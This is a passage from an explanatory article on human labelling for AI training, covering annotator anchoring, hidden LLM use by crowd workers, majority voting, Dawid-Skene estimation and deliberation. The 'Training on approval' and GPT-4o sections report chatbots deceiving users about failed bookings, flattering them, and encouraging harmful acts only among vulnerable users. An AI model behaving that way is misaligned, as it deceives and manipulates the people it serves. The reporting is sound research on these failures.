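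The suggestions didn't save time. Unaided annotators took 54 seconds per remark, while those with GPT-4's help took 66 to 79, though they also had to rate the suggestions. People with suggestions felt more confident and did about as well as the others on the basic comprehension questions. The experiment had no independent answers to check against, so they may also have been right to accept the suggestions.

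In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used a task that did have reference answers. Crowd workers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, and an AI fact-checker gave different groups different kinds of help. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only about 60 percent of these, while unaided individuals in this experiment averaged 69 percent.

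Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy from 71 to 86 percent when the fact-checker was right, but made them significantly less accurate than people working alone when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the fact-checker was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong (64 percent against 62). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, had warned that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. The experiment supports a milder version of that warning, since raters still rejected some of the fact-checker's verdicts.

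For the comment sorter, this kind of deference lowers the share of errors that the annotator fixes, and so raises the floor. The effort of making a correction matters too. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check supposedly AI-generated greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent against 66, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. That fits the formula, because if the annotator fixes half as many errors and spoils half as many correct answers, the floor stays at 3.2 percent and the loop takes longer to reach it.

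The kind of error made a much bigger difference. People caught 82 percent of misspelt figures, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the annotation rules. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21 percent of people accepted it. If annotators in a loop fixed 31 percent of errors and made 79 percent of correct answers wrong, the loop would settle with about 72 percent of answers wrong. That calculation relies heavily on a single table, but it suggests that the annotator who misreads every sarcastic attack isn't far-fetched.

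A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, but attitudes to AI did. Among participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than enthusiasts. If a site has only one annotator, its model could therefore depend on how that person feels about automation.

### When feedback depends on the model's progress

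People may also judge an answer by what they have come to expect from the model. Suppose someone training a chatbot gives a thumbs up whenever it cites a source. After a month the chatbot always cites sources, so the person stops giving the thumbs up. If the training program counts a missing thumbs up as a lower score, it will treat citing sources as less valuable than before, even though the person's preference hasn't changed. Asking the person to choose between two answers from the same model avoids part of this problem, since they judge both by the same expectations.

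Beck and colleagues tested whether a model's early performance makes annotators more trusting or suspicious of its later suggestions. The first three suggestions people saw were either all correct or all wrong, but this had no meaningful effect on how they handled the next seven. The experiment covered only ten tables in one sitting, so it can't show what happens when someone works with a model for months.

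Jain and colleagues ran their experiments in several waves. Raters' unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75 percent in the first wave to 83 percent in the last, after many had practised. By then, showing them evidence no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone. A project that tests its labelling screen once, on beginners, may therefore choose a kind of help that makes its experienced annotators less accurate.

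### Annotators who use AI

Annotators can also get model suggestions that the project didn't intend. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that crowd workers used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries they submitted in one task. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30 percent. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. But summaries from workers who had been asked not to use AI contained fewer of the essential keywords.

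Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they thought came from a language model. Their usual clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, but these clues can also lead to false accusations. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

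Companies that train chatbots have the same problem. In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their work. Mercor, which hires some of them, said it removes anyone it confirms has done this. Reviewers had instructions in an internal document not to explain their suspicions to the people they reviewed, because that would help cheats hide. Withholding the explanation also makes it harder for an honest worker to answer a mistaken suspicion. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox they sometimes deliberately chose the worst answer, but doubted it mattered because hundreds of others were rating too. Other people's ratings are less likely to offset a bad one when only one person rates each comparison.

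Copying a model's labels doesn't always reduce accuracy. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with trained annotators about as well as the trained annotators agreed with each other, and crowd workers agreed with the trained annotators less. A crowd worker who secretly copies a good model may therefore hand in better labels, but the people running the project think they have paid for human judgment. If the news site's annotator pasted in the sorter's own labels, the error rate would stay at 20 percent while agreement between the annotator and the sorter reached 100 percent. Copying from another model would replace the sorter's errors with that model's.

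When a label is a single word such as "attack", writing style can't reveal that an annotator copied it from a language model. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead check whether annotators agree in ways that the model's labels can't explain. Suppose that, among the comments the model calls attacks, careful annotators all consider the same 60 percent to be attacks. Two careful annotators then always agree when they judge the same comment, but their answers match only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) when they judge different comments, a difference of 48 points. An annotator who copies the model says "attack" every time, so they match a careful colleague 60 percent of the time in both cases, a difference of 0.

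The method worked well in the researchers' simulations of simple cheating, but it needs several people per item and a language model similar to the one the cheaters use. It is also less dependable when someone forms an opinion and then adjusts it after seeing the model's answer, a behavior that is hard to distinguish from ordinary anchoring.

### Training on approval

In the cases described so far, the model influences annotators only by showing them answers, but RLHF and similar methods also reward a model for producing whatever its raters like. Raters sometimes like flattery or agreement, and researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

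In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on positive and negative ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The chatbot talked to users about personal problems, booked tickets, advised on risky choices and discussed politics. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed without users seeing it, and they reacted badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and to agree with extreme political views.

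In another experiment, only 2 percent of the users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Suppose that 80 percent of ordinary users approve of sensible advice and none approve of harmful advice, while 20 percent of the other group approve of sensible advice and 90 percent approve of harmful advice. The chatbot then gets the most approval by giving harmful advice to that group and sensible advice to everyone else.

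| Chatbot's behaviour | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 78.8% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 1.8% |
| Harmful advice only for those who reward it | 80.2% |

Targeting raises approval by only 1.4 points, but nothing in the ratings counts against it.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. In the booking task, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change, and always showed none when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

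The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they admit that some of the set-ups are unrealistic. They point to a separate experiment with real people in which RLHF taught models to mislead annotators about facts and code. They also argue that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer and can only learn tricks that work on average. A loop with one annotator lacks that protection, because the same person judges every answer and the model can learn that person's weaknesses without having to identify who is judging.

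Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot answers would get a heart, or "Love" reaction. They combined this model's score with scores for helpfulness and safety, then tested the resulting chatbots on real users. A small weight on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 percent, and a larger one by 28 percent. The helpfulness and safety scores fell, though helpfulness fell only slightly with the smaller weight. When the researchers optimized too hard for hearts, the chatbot began ending its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!"

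Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages get a heart, so a 28 percent rise is an increase from roughly 1,000 hearts per million messages to 1,280. Users tend to give hearts in emotional conversations and when saying goodbye. They seldom give them when the chatbot refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse, so the reward model learned to give lower scores to some valid refusals.

### The GPT-4o update

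In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from its account how much the user ratings alone contributed.

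OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to rely on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Adding more users doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because millions of people who each rate their own conversation are still isolated annotators. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may reasonably give a thumbs up. They can't see whether the chatbot gives every business plan the same praise, which would make the praise worthless. OpenAI's testers were better placed to notice, since they spent a lot of time with each new model and could compare it with earlier ones.

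In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This may help if users tire of flattery or eventually suffer from bad advice. But Han and colleagues found that users of Meta's chatbot who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using it in the second week. This is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that user retention is a good test of a chatbot's honesty.

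### Keeping some judgments outside the loop

The simplest check is to have someone relabel a random sample without seeing the model's suggestions or the existing labels. The choice of person limits which errors the check can find. If the news site's annotator relabels 200 comments blind, differences from their earlier labels may reveal anchoring, but the annotator will still mark the 20 or so sarcastic attacks as harmless. A second person who understands sarcasm would disagree with all of those labels. Rare problems need larger samples, because if sarcastic attacks made up 1 percent of comments, a random 200 would contain none about 13 percent of the time.

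To make a check blind, the suggestion has to be hidden from the annotator; telling them to ignore it isn't enough. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which tested changes to a language model, an outside annotator worked from a file that left out both the experimental condition and the result of an automatic filter.

The results of blind checks can still be hard to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports a check in which eight people labelled items without seeing an automatic judge's verdicts. The judge's measured precision, the share of its positive verdicts that people confirmed, was 0.456, a large change from an earlier study. But the people had much briefer instructions than the judge and barely agreed with each other (kappa was 0.135), so the change can't be attributed to blinding alone.

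Annotators can also label first and see the model's answer afterwards. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used this order to label what texts in several languages reveal about their speakers. The model still helped catch oversights, such as a missing "vegetarian" label for a speaker who remarked in Italian that something "doesn't look vegetarian". Projects that use this order should keep both the original and the revised label, because annotators may defer to the model when revising. Labelling first also rules out any time savings from model suggestions, though in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* suggestions saved no time.

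Active moderation, where people decide only the cases in which the model has low confidence, can also help if that confidence is a good guide to the model's accuracy. Jain and colleagues tried this with the AI fact-checker, with people deciding by majority vote. Accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the fact-checker alone to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when people could see its evidence but not its verdict. But the settled comment sorter would probably label sarcastic attacks as harmless with high confidence, so nobody would review them.

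A test set has to come from people whom the model hasn't influenced. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 on such a set, compared with 0.79 on labels from annotators it had influenced. Labels from a different language model are a poor substitute. In the same study, Llama scored 0.44 against the unaided annotators but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, which suggests that the two models label some things in the same way.

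For models trained on approval, the most useful checks don't depend on whether the user was pleased. The airline's records can show whether a booking exists, however happy the customer was. No such record can show whether a reply was flattery, so OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases and let behaviour problems block a launch even when users' ratings are good. Tests of average behaviour could still miss a chatbot that misleads only 2 percent of its users. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which includes the targeted users.

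## Is it enough to ask several people separately?

Instead of relying on one annotator, the news site could have five people label the same comments separately and keep the label with the most votes for each comment. Researchers call this aggregation, which means combining several people's labels for an item into one result. How much a majority vote helps depends on how often each person is right and whether they make the same mistakes.

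### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose that every comment has a right label, that each annotator finds it 70 percent of the time, and that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If annotators judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 78 percent of the time, and a majority of five about 84 percent. On comments that mislead most people, voting makes the result worse. If each annotator is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right about 32 percent of the time, so the site would do better to ask one person. The Marquis de Condorcet described both effects in 1785.

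A real project has both kinds of comment. Suppose annotators are right 80 percent of the time on three-quarters of the comments and 40 percent of the time on the rest, perhaps because those are sarcastic and look like praise. Each person is still right 70 percent of the time overall.

| Annotators | Right on ordinary comments | Right on misleading comments | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 70% |
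| 3 | 90% | 35% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 79% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 80% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 75% |

Five annotators now reach 79 percent instead of 84, and adding people beyond about eleven makes the result worse. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as a group grows, the share of items its majority gets wrong approaches the share on which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right. In this case, that share is a quarter. To do better, the site has to change what the annotators know, perhaps by rewriting the guidelines or letting annotators in the minority explain their answers.

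### Mistakes that people share

Annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes, because they read the same guidelines and see the same screen. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone always errs together. Shared errors make the share of correct votes vary more from item to item. For *n* people, the variance is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if their errors were unrelated. The group therefore counts as

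n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent people. Five people whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 5 / 2.2, or about 2.3. A hundred are worth just under 3.3, and no number exceeds 1/*r*, which is 3.3. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (2013) reached the same limit for groups of models, with an approximation that it admits is a stretch.

The formula describes how much the vote varies, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy. In the table above, any two annotators' errors correlate at about 0.14 because they find the same comments hard. By the formula, five of these annotators are equivalent to 3.2 independent ones, and their accuracy of 79 percent is close to that of three independent people. But 101 of them are equivalent to almost seven independent people, who would be right 87 percent of the time, while the 101 annotators are right only 75 percent of the time.

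*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language models that judged the same 1,000 or so items, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. People may differ from each other more than language models do, but a unanimous vote is weak evidence that an answer is right if the voters tend to make the same mistakes.

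*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), a study of agreement in image labelling, also found diminishing returns from adding simulated human annotators. Agreement scores rose steeply with the first few annotators and much more slowly after six to eight. Scores fell when the group included annotators who followed different conventions, such as where to draw the edge of an object.

### Working out whom to trust

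A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight, although some are more accurate than others. Knowing each person's accuracy would help the site guess the right labels, but it can't calculate that accuracy directly without the right labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this problem for medical records, where a patient's true answer may not be available. Its method starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate the error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats.

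Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each label the same ten comments as attacks or harmless. They all agree on three. Ben is outvoted on three, Cleo on another three, and Ana on one, which only she calls an attack. To keep the calculation short, we assume that attacks and harmless comments are equally common and that each person is as accurate on one kind as on the other.

1. Estimate the true labels. The first time, use the majority vote.
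2. Estimate each person's accuracy against those labels. Ana matches nine of the ten, and Ben and Cleo match seven each.
3. Estimate the labels again with these accuracies. If Ana's comment is an attack, Ana is right and the others are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081. If it is harmless, the figure is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The chance that it is an attack is 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.049), or 62 percent.
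4. Go back to step 2, now counting that comment as 62 percent attack and 38 percent harmless, and treating the other nine in the same way.

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right on the disputed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 62% |
| Second | 90% | 63% | 75% |
| Third | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| Once settled | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The first round overturns the majority. The only evidence for trusting Ana is that Ben and Cleo each agree with Ana on six comments but with each other on only four. After many more rounds, the estimates settle on Ana being infallible, which ten comments are too few to establish.

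The full method gives each person a table of error rates instead of one accuracy. This helps when an annotator misses sarcasm but never mistakes a harmless comment for an attack, because their "attack" votes deserve much more weight than their "harmless" ones. But with ten labels, each table has 90 numbers to estimate. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, and describes the single-accuracy version as a simpler alternative.

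### Where the method fails

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that with only one label per comment, step 1 treats every label as true and step 2 then rates everyone as perfect. They add that projects rarely collect more than three to five labels per item, and that with so few the method gains little over a majority vote. They also compared models trained on a collection of photographs, each labeled by about nine annotators. The model's F1 score was 0.433 when trained on majority votes, 0.447 when trained on labels estimated by Dawid and Skene's method, and 0.512 when trained on the collection's final reference labels. The method therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between majority votes and reference labels.

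When each item has only one label, Khetan and colleagues train a model on everyone's labels and compare each person's labels with the model's predictions. Someone who answers at random will disagree with the model more often than a careful annotator. This works if each person labels many items and the errors are scattered. If everyone overlooks sarcasm, the model will learn the same mistake, and all the annotators will look reliable.

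Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness. Its key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose Ben and Cleo both mistake sarcasm for harmless banter and agree on all ten comments, while Ana dissents on the three sarcastic ones. The first round rates Ben and Cleo as 100 percent reliable and Ana as 70 percent. Later rounds can't correct this, because the calculation now gives Ben and Cleo no chance of being wrong. A majority vote would get the same three comments wrong, but it wouldn't also rate Ana as unreliable.

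People can also be good at one kind of item and bad at another. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case with two types of item and two groups of workers in which a plain majority vote does better than Dawid and Skene's method.

### Which of two stories is more alike?

Competition organisers used a simplified version of the method to judge the quality of their own labels. For *SemEval-2026 Task 4*, Hatzel, Artemova and colleagues (2026) had 12 experienced annotators read a story summary and decide which of two others was more similar to it. At least two people judged each of 1,237 sets of stories. They agreed on 831 and disagreed on 406, and a third person settled 208 of the disagreements. The organisers dropped the other 198, which left 1,039 labels. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that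 allows for more than two annotators, was 0.33.

From these votes, Hatzel and colleagues estimated that each annotator was right about 78 percent of the time. If two such people agree, either both are right or both are wrong:

0.78² / (0.78² + 0.22²) = 0.608 / 0.657 ≈ 0.93

The paper's own figure is almost 92 percent because it accounts for annotators' tendency to pick the first story, which they did 58 percent of the time. Both annotators saw the stories in the same order, so this habit could make them agree regardless of the stories' content. Where the first two disagreed, their votes cancel out and the label is only as accurate as the third person's, at 78 percent. The weighted average of the two figures is 89 percent.

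Hatzel and colleagues call this estimate an upper bound because it assumes that all annotators are equally good and all stories equally hard. These assumptions matter a lot because the estimate is based mainly on how often two people agreed, which was 67 percent of the time. People would also agree that often if about a third of the sets had an obvious answer and they tossed a coin on the rest. In that case, almost half of the 831 agreed labels would be coincidences.

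The organisers kept only sets on which two language models disagreed, so the stories were unusually hard to judge. When they reviewed the most difficult ones, they found highly ambiguous cases but no clear mistakes. They concluded that a single correct label doesn't fully capture the task, and they released the individual votes.

### When disagreement is the answer

Human label variation is disagreement between competent annotators that comes from real ambiguity or different values rather than mistakes. Collecting a single label per item hides it. Xu, Santosh and Plank argue in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that datasets should preserve this variation as an end in itself (the meaning of *Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the range of people's values. They cite an analysis of two chatbot preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on over 30 percent of the comparisons. Fewer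 than a quarter of those disagreements came from error alone.

Dawid and Skene's method can make the loss worse when there is no right answer, because it treats people with an unusual view as unreliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues apply it to chatbot comparisons in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), with a table of error rates for each annotator. They assume each pair of responses has a true preference, though they describe it as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer. In the paracetamol example, people who consistently want a chatbot to be cautious could then lose influence because most of the other annotators don't want that.

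Ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote the same as a 5–0 vote. Huang and colleagues preserve some of the disagreement by giving a pair with a split vote less weight, though always at least half as much as a unanimous one. The model still learns a preference in only one direction from each split pair.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

Engineers can instead train the model on the vote shares, known as soft labels. If 60 percent of annotators call a comment an attack and the model gives it a probability *p*, the penalty is

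−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln (1 − p)

This penalty is smallest when *p* is 0.6, whereas with the majority label it keeps falling as *p* approaches 1. *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification* (2022) uses this approach with satellite images that ten experts voted on independently.

Suitable data for chatbots are scarce. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), many public datasets have varied annotators but not several votes on the same pair of responses. MultiPref is an exception, with two crowd workers and two experts judging every pair. A handful of votes also gives only a crude estimate of public opinion. If 60 percent of the public would call a remark an attack, a majority of five randomly chosen people will vote the other way 32 percent of the time. The share who call it an attack is typically off by about 22 percentage points with five people and about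 5 with 100.

Vote shares don't show whether people were unsure or held opposite views, and neither do single votes pooled across many pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict both an average score for each answer and how widely opinions of it vary. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every average and every spread predicts the same votes. The paper therefore adds labels for whether each answer passes a low threshold and a high one. This improved results on four datasets with split votes, but the added labels came from other reward models and AI judges, not from people.

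Another approach is to model each annotator separately. This requires many labels from each person, but it can reveal who disagrees. Khetan and colleagues mention a 2017 system that trained a separate final layer for each expert, and they doubt it could handle thousands of workers. Jury learning, Coyne's example of authority, also models annotators separately.

All of these methods require the individual labels, which is why Xu, Santosh and Plank ask researchers to publish them. Nobody can recover those labels from a dataset that contains only averages or majority labels. HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, first included only the average of five people's scores and later added the individual scores.

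### Several acceptable answers

The question given to annotators can also hide their agreement. If the question is when Malaysia became independent, people may accept either 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak. Annotators who have to choose one year will still produce a winner, even if they would all accept both.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark chatbot answers as acceptable or not. Three people judged the three answers to each of 107 prompts, many about sensitive subjects such as religion and language. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers each had majority support, so keeping only one would discard an answer that most of the judges accepted.

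That figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers. They accepted 65 percent of them, and accepting that share at random would have left about 80 percent of prompts with two or more majority-supported answers. The evidence that the discarded answers expressed coherent points of view must therefore come from participants' written reasons. In one example, two of three people accepted an answer about speaking Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business habits, while the winning answer gave practical advice.

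Chua and colleagues also found that the first answer won 57 prompts and the third only 14, though people had accepted the first 212 times and the third 193 times. But 44 prompts had no unique winner, so the rule for breaking ties may explain much of this difference. A real reward model would also be less drastic than their comparison suggests, because it scores every answer and can still give the runner-up a high score. Still, the study shows that a forced choice records a second good answer the same way as a bad one.

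### Sometimes there is a right answer

Much labelling has little to do with values. The maximum safe dose of paracetamol, for example, is a matter of fact, and some labels differ only because an annotator pressed the wrong key. Keeping every label also keeps wrong answers and slips, which Xu, Santosh and Plank acknowledge are hard to separate from real variation in practice.

A deployed system may also have to choose, as the comment sorter does when it hides a comment or leaves it up. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare this to a court, which issues one binding judgment by majority vote but records the dissenting opinions. The comparison suggests keeping the votes until the decision, because the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the site thinks that wrongly hiding a harmless comment is twice as bad as leaving an attack up, it should hide a comment only when the chance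 that it is an attack exceeds two-thirds. A majority vote during labelling fixes the cut-off at half, so a comment that three of five annotators called an attack enters the training data simply as an attack, even though 60 percent is too low for the site to hide it.

### When is a second label worth paying for?

A budget of 12,000 labels can cover 12,000 comments once or 4,000 comments three times. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) uses these two options as baselines. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

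If the site only wants to know which of two sorters is better, it should label each comment once. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved this for large budgets, and a search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found the same for small ones. If annotators are right 70 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4 percent of the time, which makes the measured difference between the sorters 1.42 times as large. But the same number of labels then covers only a third as many comments, which makes the result √3, or 1.73, times as noisy, so the noise grows more than the difference does. Dorner and Hardt note exceptions, such as when comments are expensive or when labelling errors favour the worse sorter.

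Their result doesn't support relying on a lone annotator. They assume that each label comes from someone drawn at random from a crowd, so one person's habits can't affect the whole test. The result is also only about which sorter is better. These single labels don't show how good a sorter is, because even a perfect one would score only 70 percent on them.

For training, the evidence is more mixed. Khetan and colleagues calculated that labelling each item once is best if annotators are at least 82.5 percent accurate. In their experiments, single labels were best even with much less accurate annotators, but only with their own method, which can estimate each annotator's accuracy when every item has just one label. With Dawid and Skene's method, results improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, even though the number of images fell. Dorner and Hardt cite an older study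 in which repeated labels helped when the labels were very noisy, and a newer one in which single labels were better for fine-tuning language models on labels with realistic errors.

A project with several labels per item must still choose between training on all of them and training on only the majority label. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) compares the two mathematically. According to Dorner and Hardt's summary, using all the labels is better when the model's assumptions hold, but a majority vote is more robust when they don't.

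The price of a new item also matters. Comments cost the site nothing, so getting three labels per comment instead of one triples the total cost. If a medical scan costs $200 and a radiologist charges $20 to read it, getting three readings instead of one raises the cost per scan from $220 to $260, an increase of only 18 percent.

Active learning strengthens the case for checking old labels, because it selects the items that will influence the model most. In Forhad and Shi's experiments (*Deep Active Re-Labeling*, 2026), moderate labelling errors could make active learning worse than choosing items at random. Spending 20 percent of the same budget on relabelling suspicious items improved the results. They argue that asking one annotator again is mathematically equivalent to asking several. That is true when errors are random, as in their model, but not when an annotator habitually makes the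 same mistake.

A project can also save money by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This always gives the same label as a majority vote of three, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. Two annotators who are each right 70 percent of the time disagree on 42 percent of comments, so the project needs an average of 2.42 labels per comment instead of 3. But the vote shares become less informative, because nobody learns whether a third person would have disagreed with the first two.

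When people draw boxes around objects in photographs, checking someone's box is several times cheaper than drawing another. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) reports that having one person draw and a few others check costs less than having even two people draw independently. However, the checkers see the first person's answer, which may bias them towards it.

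Measuring the disagreement itself takes many more labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the best way to spend a budget depends on whether the goal is to match the spread of people's answers or to find a single true label. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for how individual raters behave across items raised the best number of raters per item from 9 to 20 on one dataset and from 40 to 100 on another.

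Few projects can afford that for every item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests giving more annotators to items that are likely to divide people and fewer to those with a strong consensus. Its models predicted the amount of disagreement from the text moderately well, but they often underestimated it on items where people took opposite sides. A site that followed their predictions could therefore assign too few annotators to some of its most divisive comments.

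## Does discussion between annotators improve labels?

In deliberation, annotators exchange reasons in a structured way, and each may then revise their label. This lets the minority explain what they noticed to the majority, which collecting more votes does not. Suppose three of five annotators mislabel "Well, you would say that", and one of the other two recognises it as a running joke. If that annotator explains the joke, all five may choose the right label. But three confident people can also talk the other two out of a correct label.

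In many of the experiments, annotators decide whether a sentence expresses that a certain person lived in a certain place, a task with clearer answers than labeling sarcasm. Official rules settle many cases. For example, a national official counts as having lived in the country, but a city official doesn't count as having lived in the city. Annotators who overlook a rule tend to make the same mistake, so a majority vote often keeps it. In a discussion, one person who quotes the rule can correct everyone.

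### Reading one counter-argument

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) lets annotators argue without being online at the same time. Each person labels a sentence, and some also write their reasons. Anyone whose label conflicts with a stored argument then reads that argument and may change their label.

In one experiment, 51 crowd workers only labelled the sentences and were right 59 percent of the time. Another 116 also had to justify each label and read an opposing argument, and their final answers were right 71 percent of the time. Before they read the opposing arguments, their answers were right 66 percent of the time, so more than half of the 12-point difference was already there. Knowing that they would have to explain themselves may have made them more careful. The researchers also couldn't rule out that less careful people had dropped out.

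The full MicroTalk system did better than spending the same money on more votes. At $1.20 per sentence, enough for 24 labels at 5 cents each, it reached 84 percent accuracy, while voting without arguments never rose above 65 percent, even when votes were weighted by each worker's estimated reliability. The test had 20 sentences, so the difference is about four sentences. The budget left out training and screening, and the 84 percent depended on keeping only workers who wrote complex explanations, as measured by a readability formula. The designers of a later system tried the same filter, but it didn't improve the quality of their workers.

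### Arguing live

That later system is *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019). It pairs two people who gave different answers in a chat window, where each can reply to what the other has said. The system can then pair them with new partners, whether they still disagree or one has persuaded the other, so one person's good argument can spread. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the rules and practise telling good justifications from bad ones. Each rule had a short name that they could cite in the chat.

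On 23 difficult sentences, live argument raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points in a group that used MicroTalk's one-shot method. The difference was statistically significant. The groups had 38 and 12 members and began with similar accuracy. After reading the transcripts, Chen and colleagues attributed 79 percent of the changed answers to a convincing argument and 18 percent to someone learning a rule of the task.

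The researchers also tried a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, where accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. This is the most impressive figure in the literature, but it comes from 12 people and seven questions, with no comparison group. They had picked puzzles with one best answer that every pilot tester accepted after hearing the reasoning, and few comments have such an answer.

### Three people, one dissenter

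Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, wanted to know which disagreements discussion can settle at all. They used the sentences about where people lived or died, along with Amazon reviews that might or might not be sarcastic. The procedure had four stages, which started an hour apart:

| Stage | What the annotators did |
|---|---|
| Label | Labelled ten texts alone, marked their evidence and predicted whether others would agree |
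| Discuss | Joined two others, with one dissenter per group, and wrote at least one comment |
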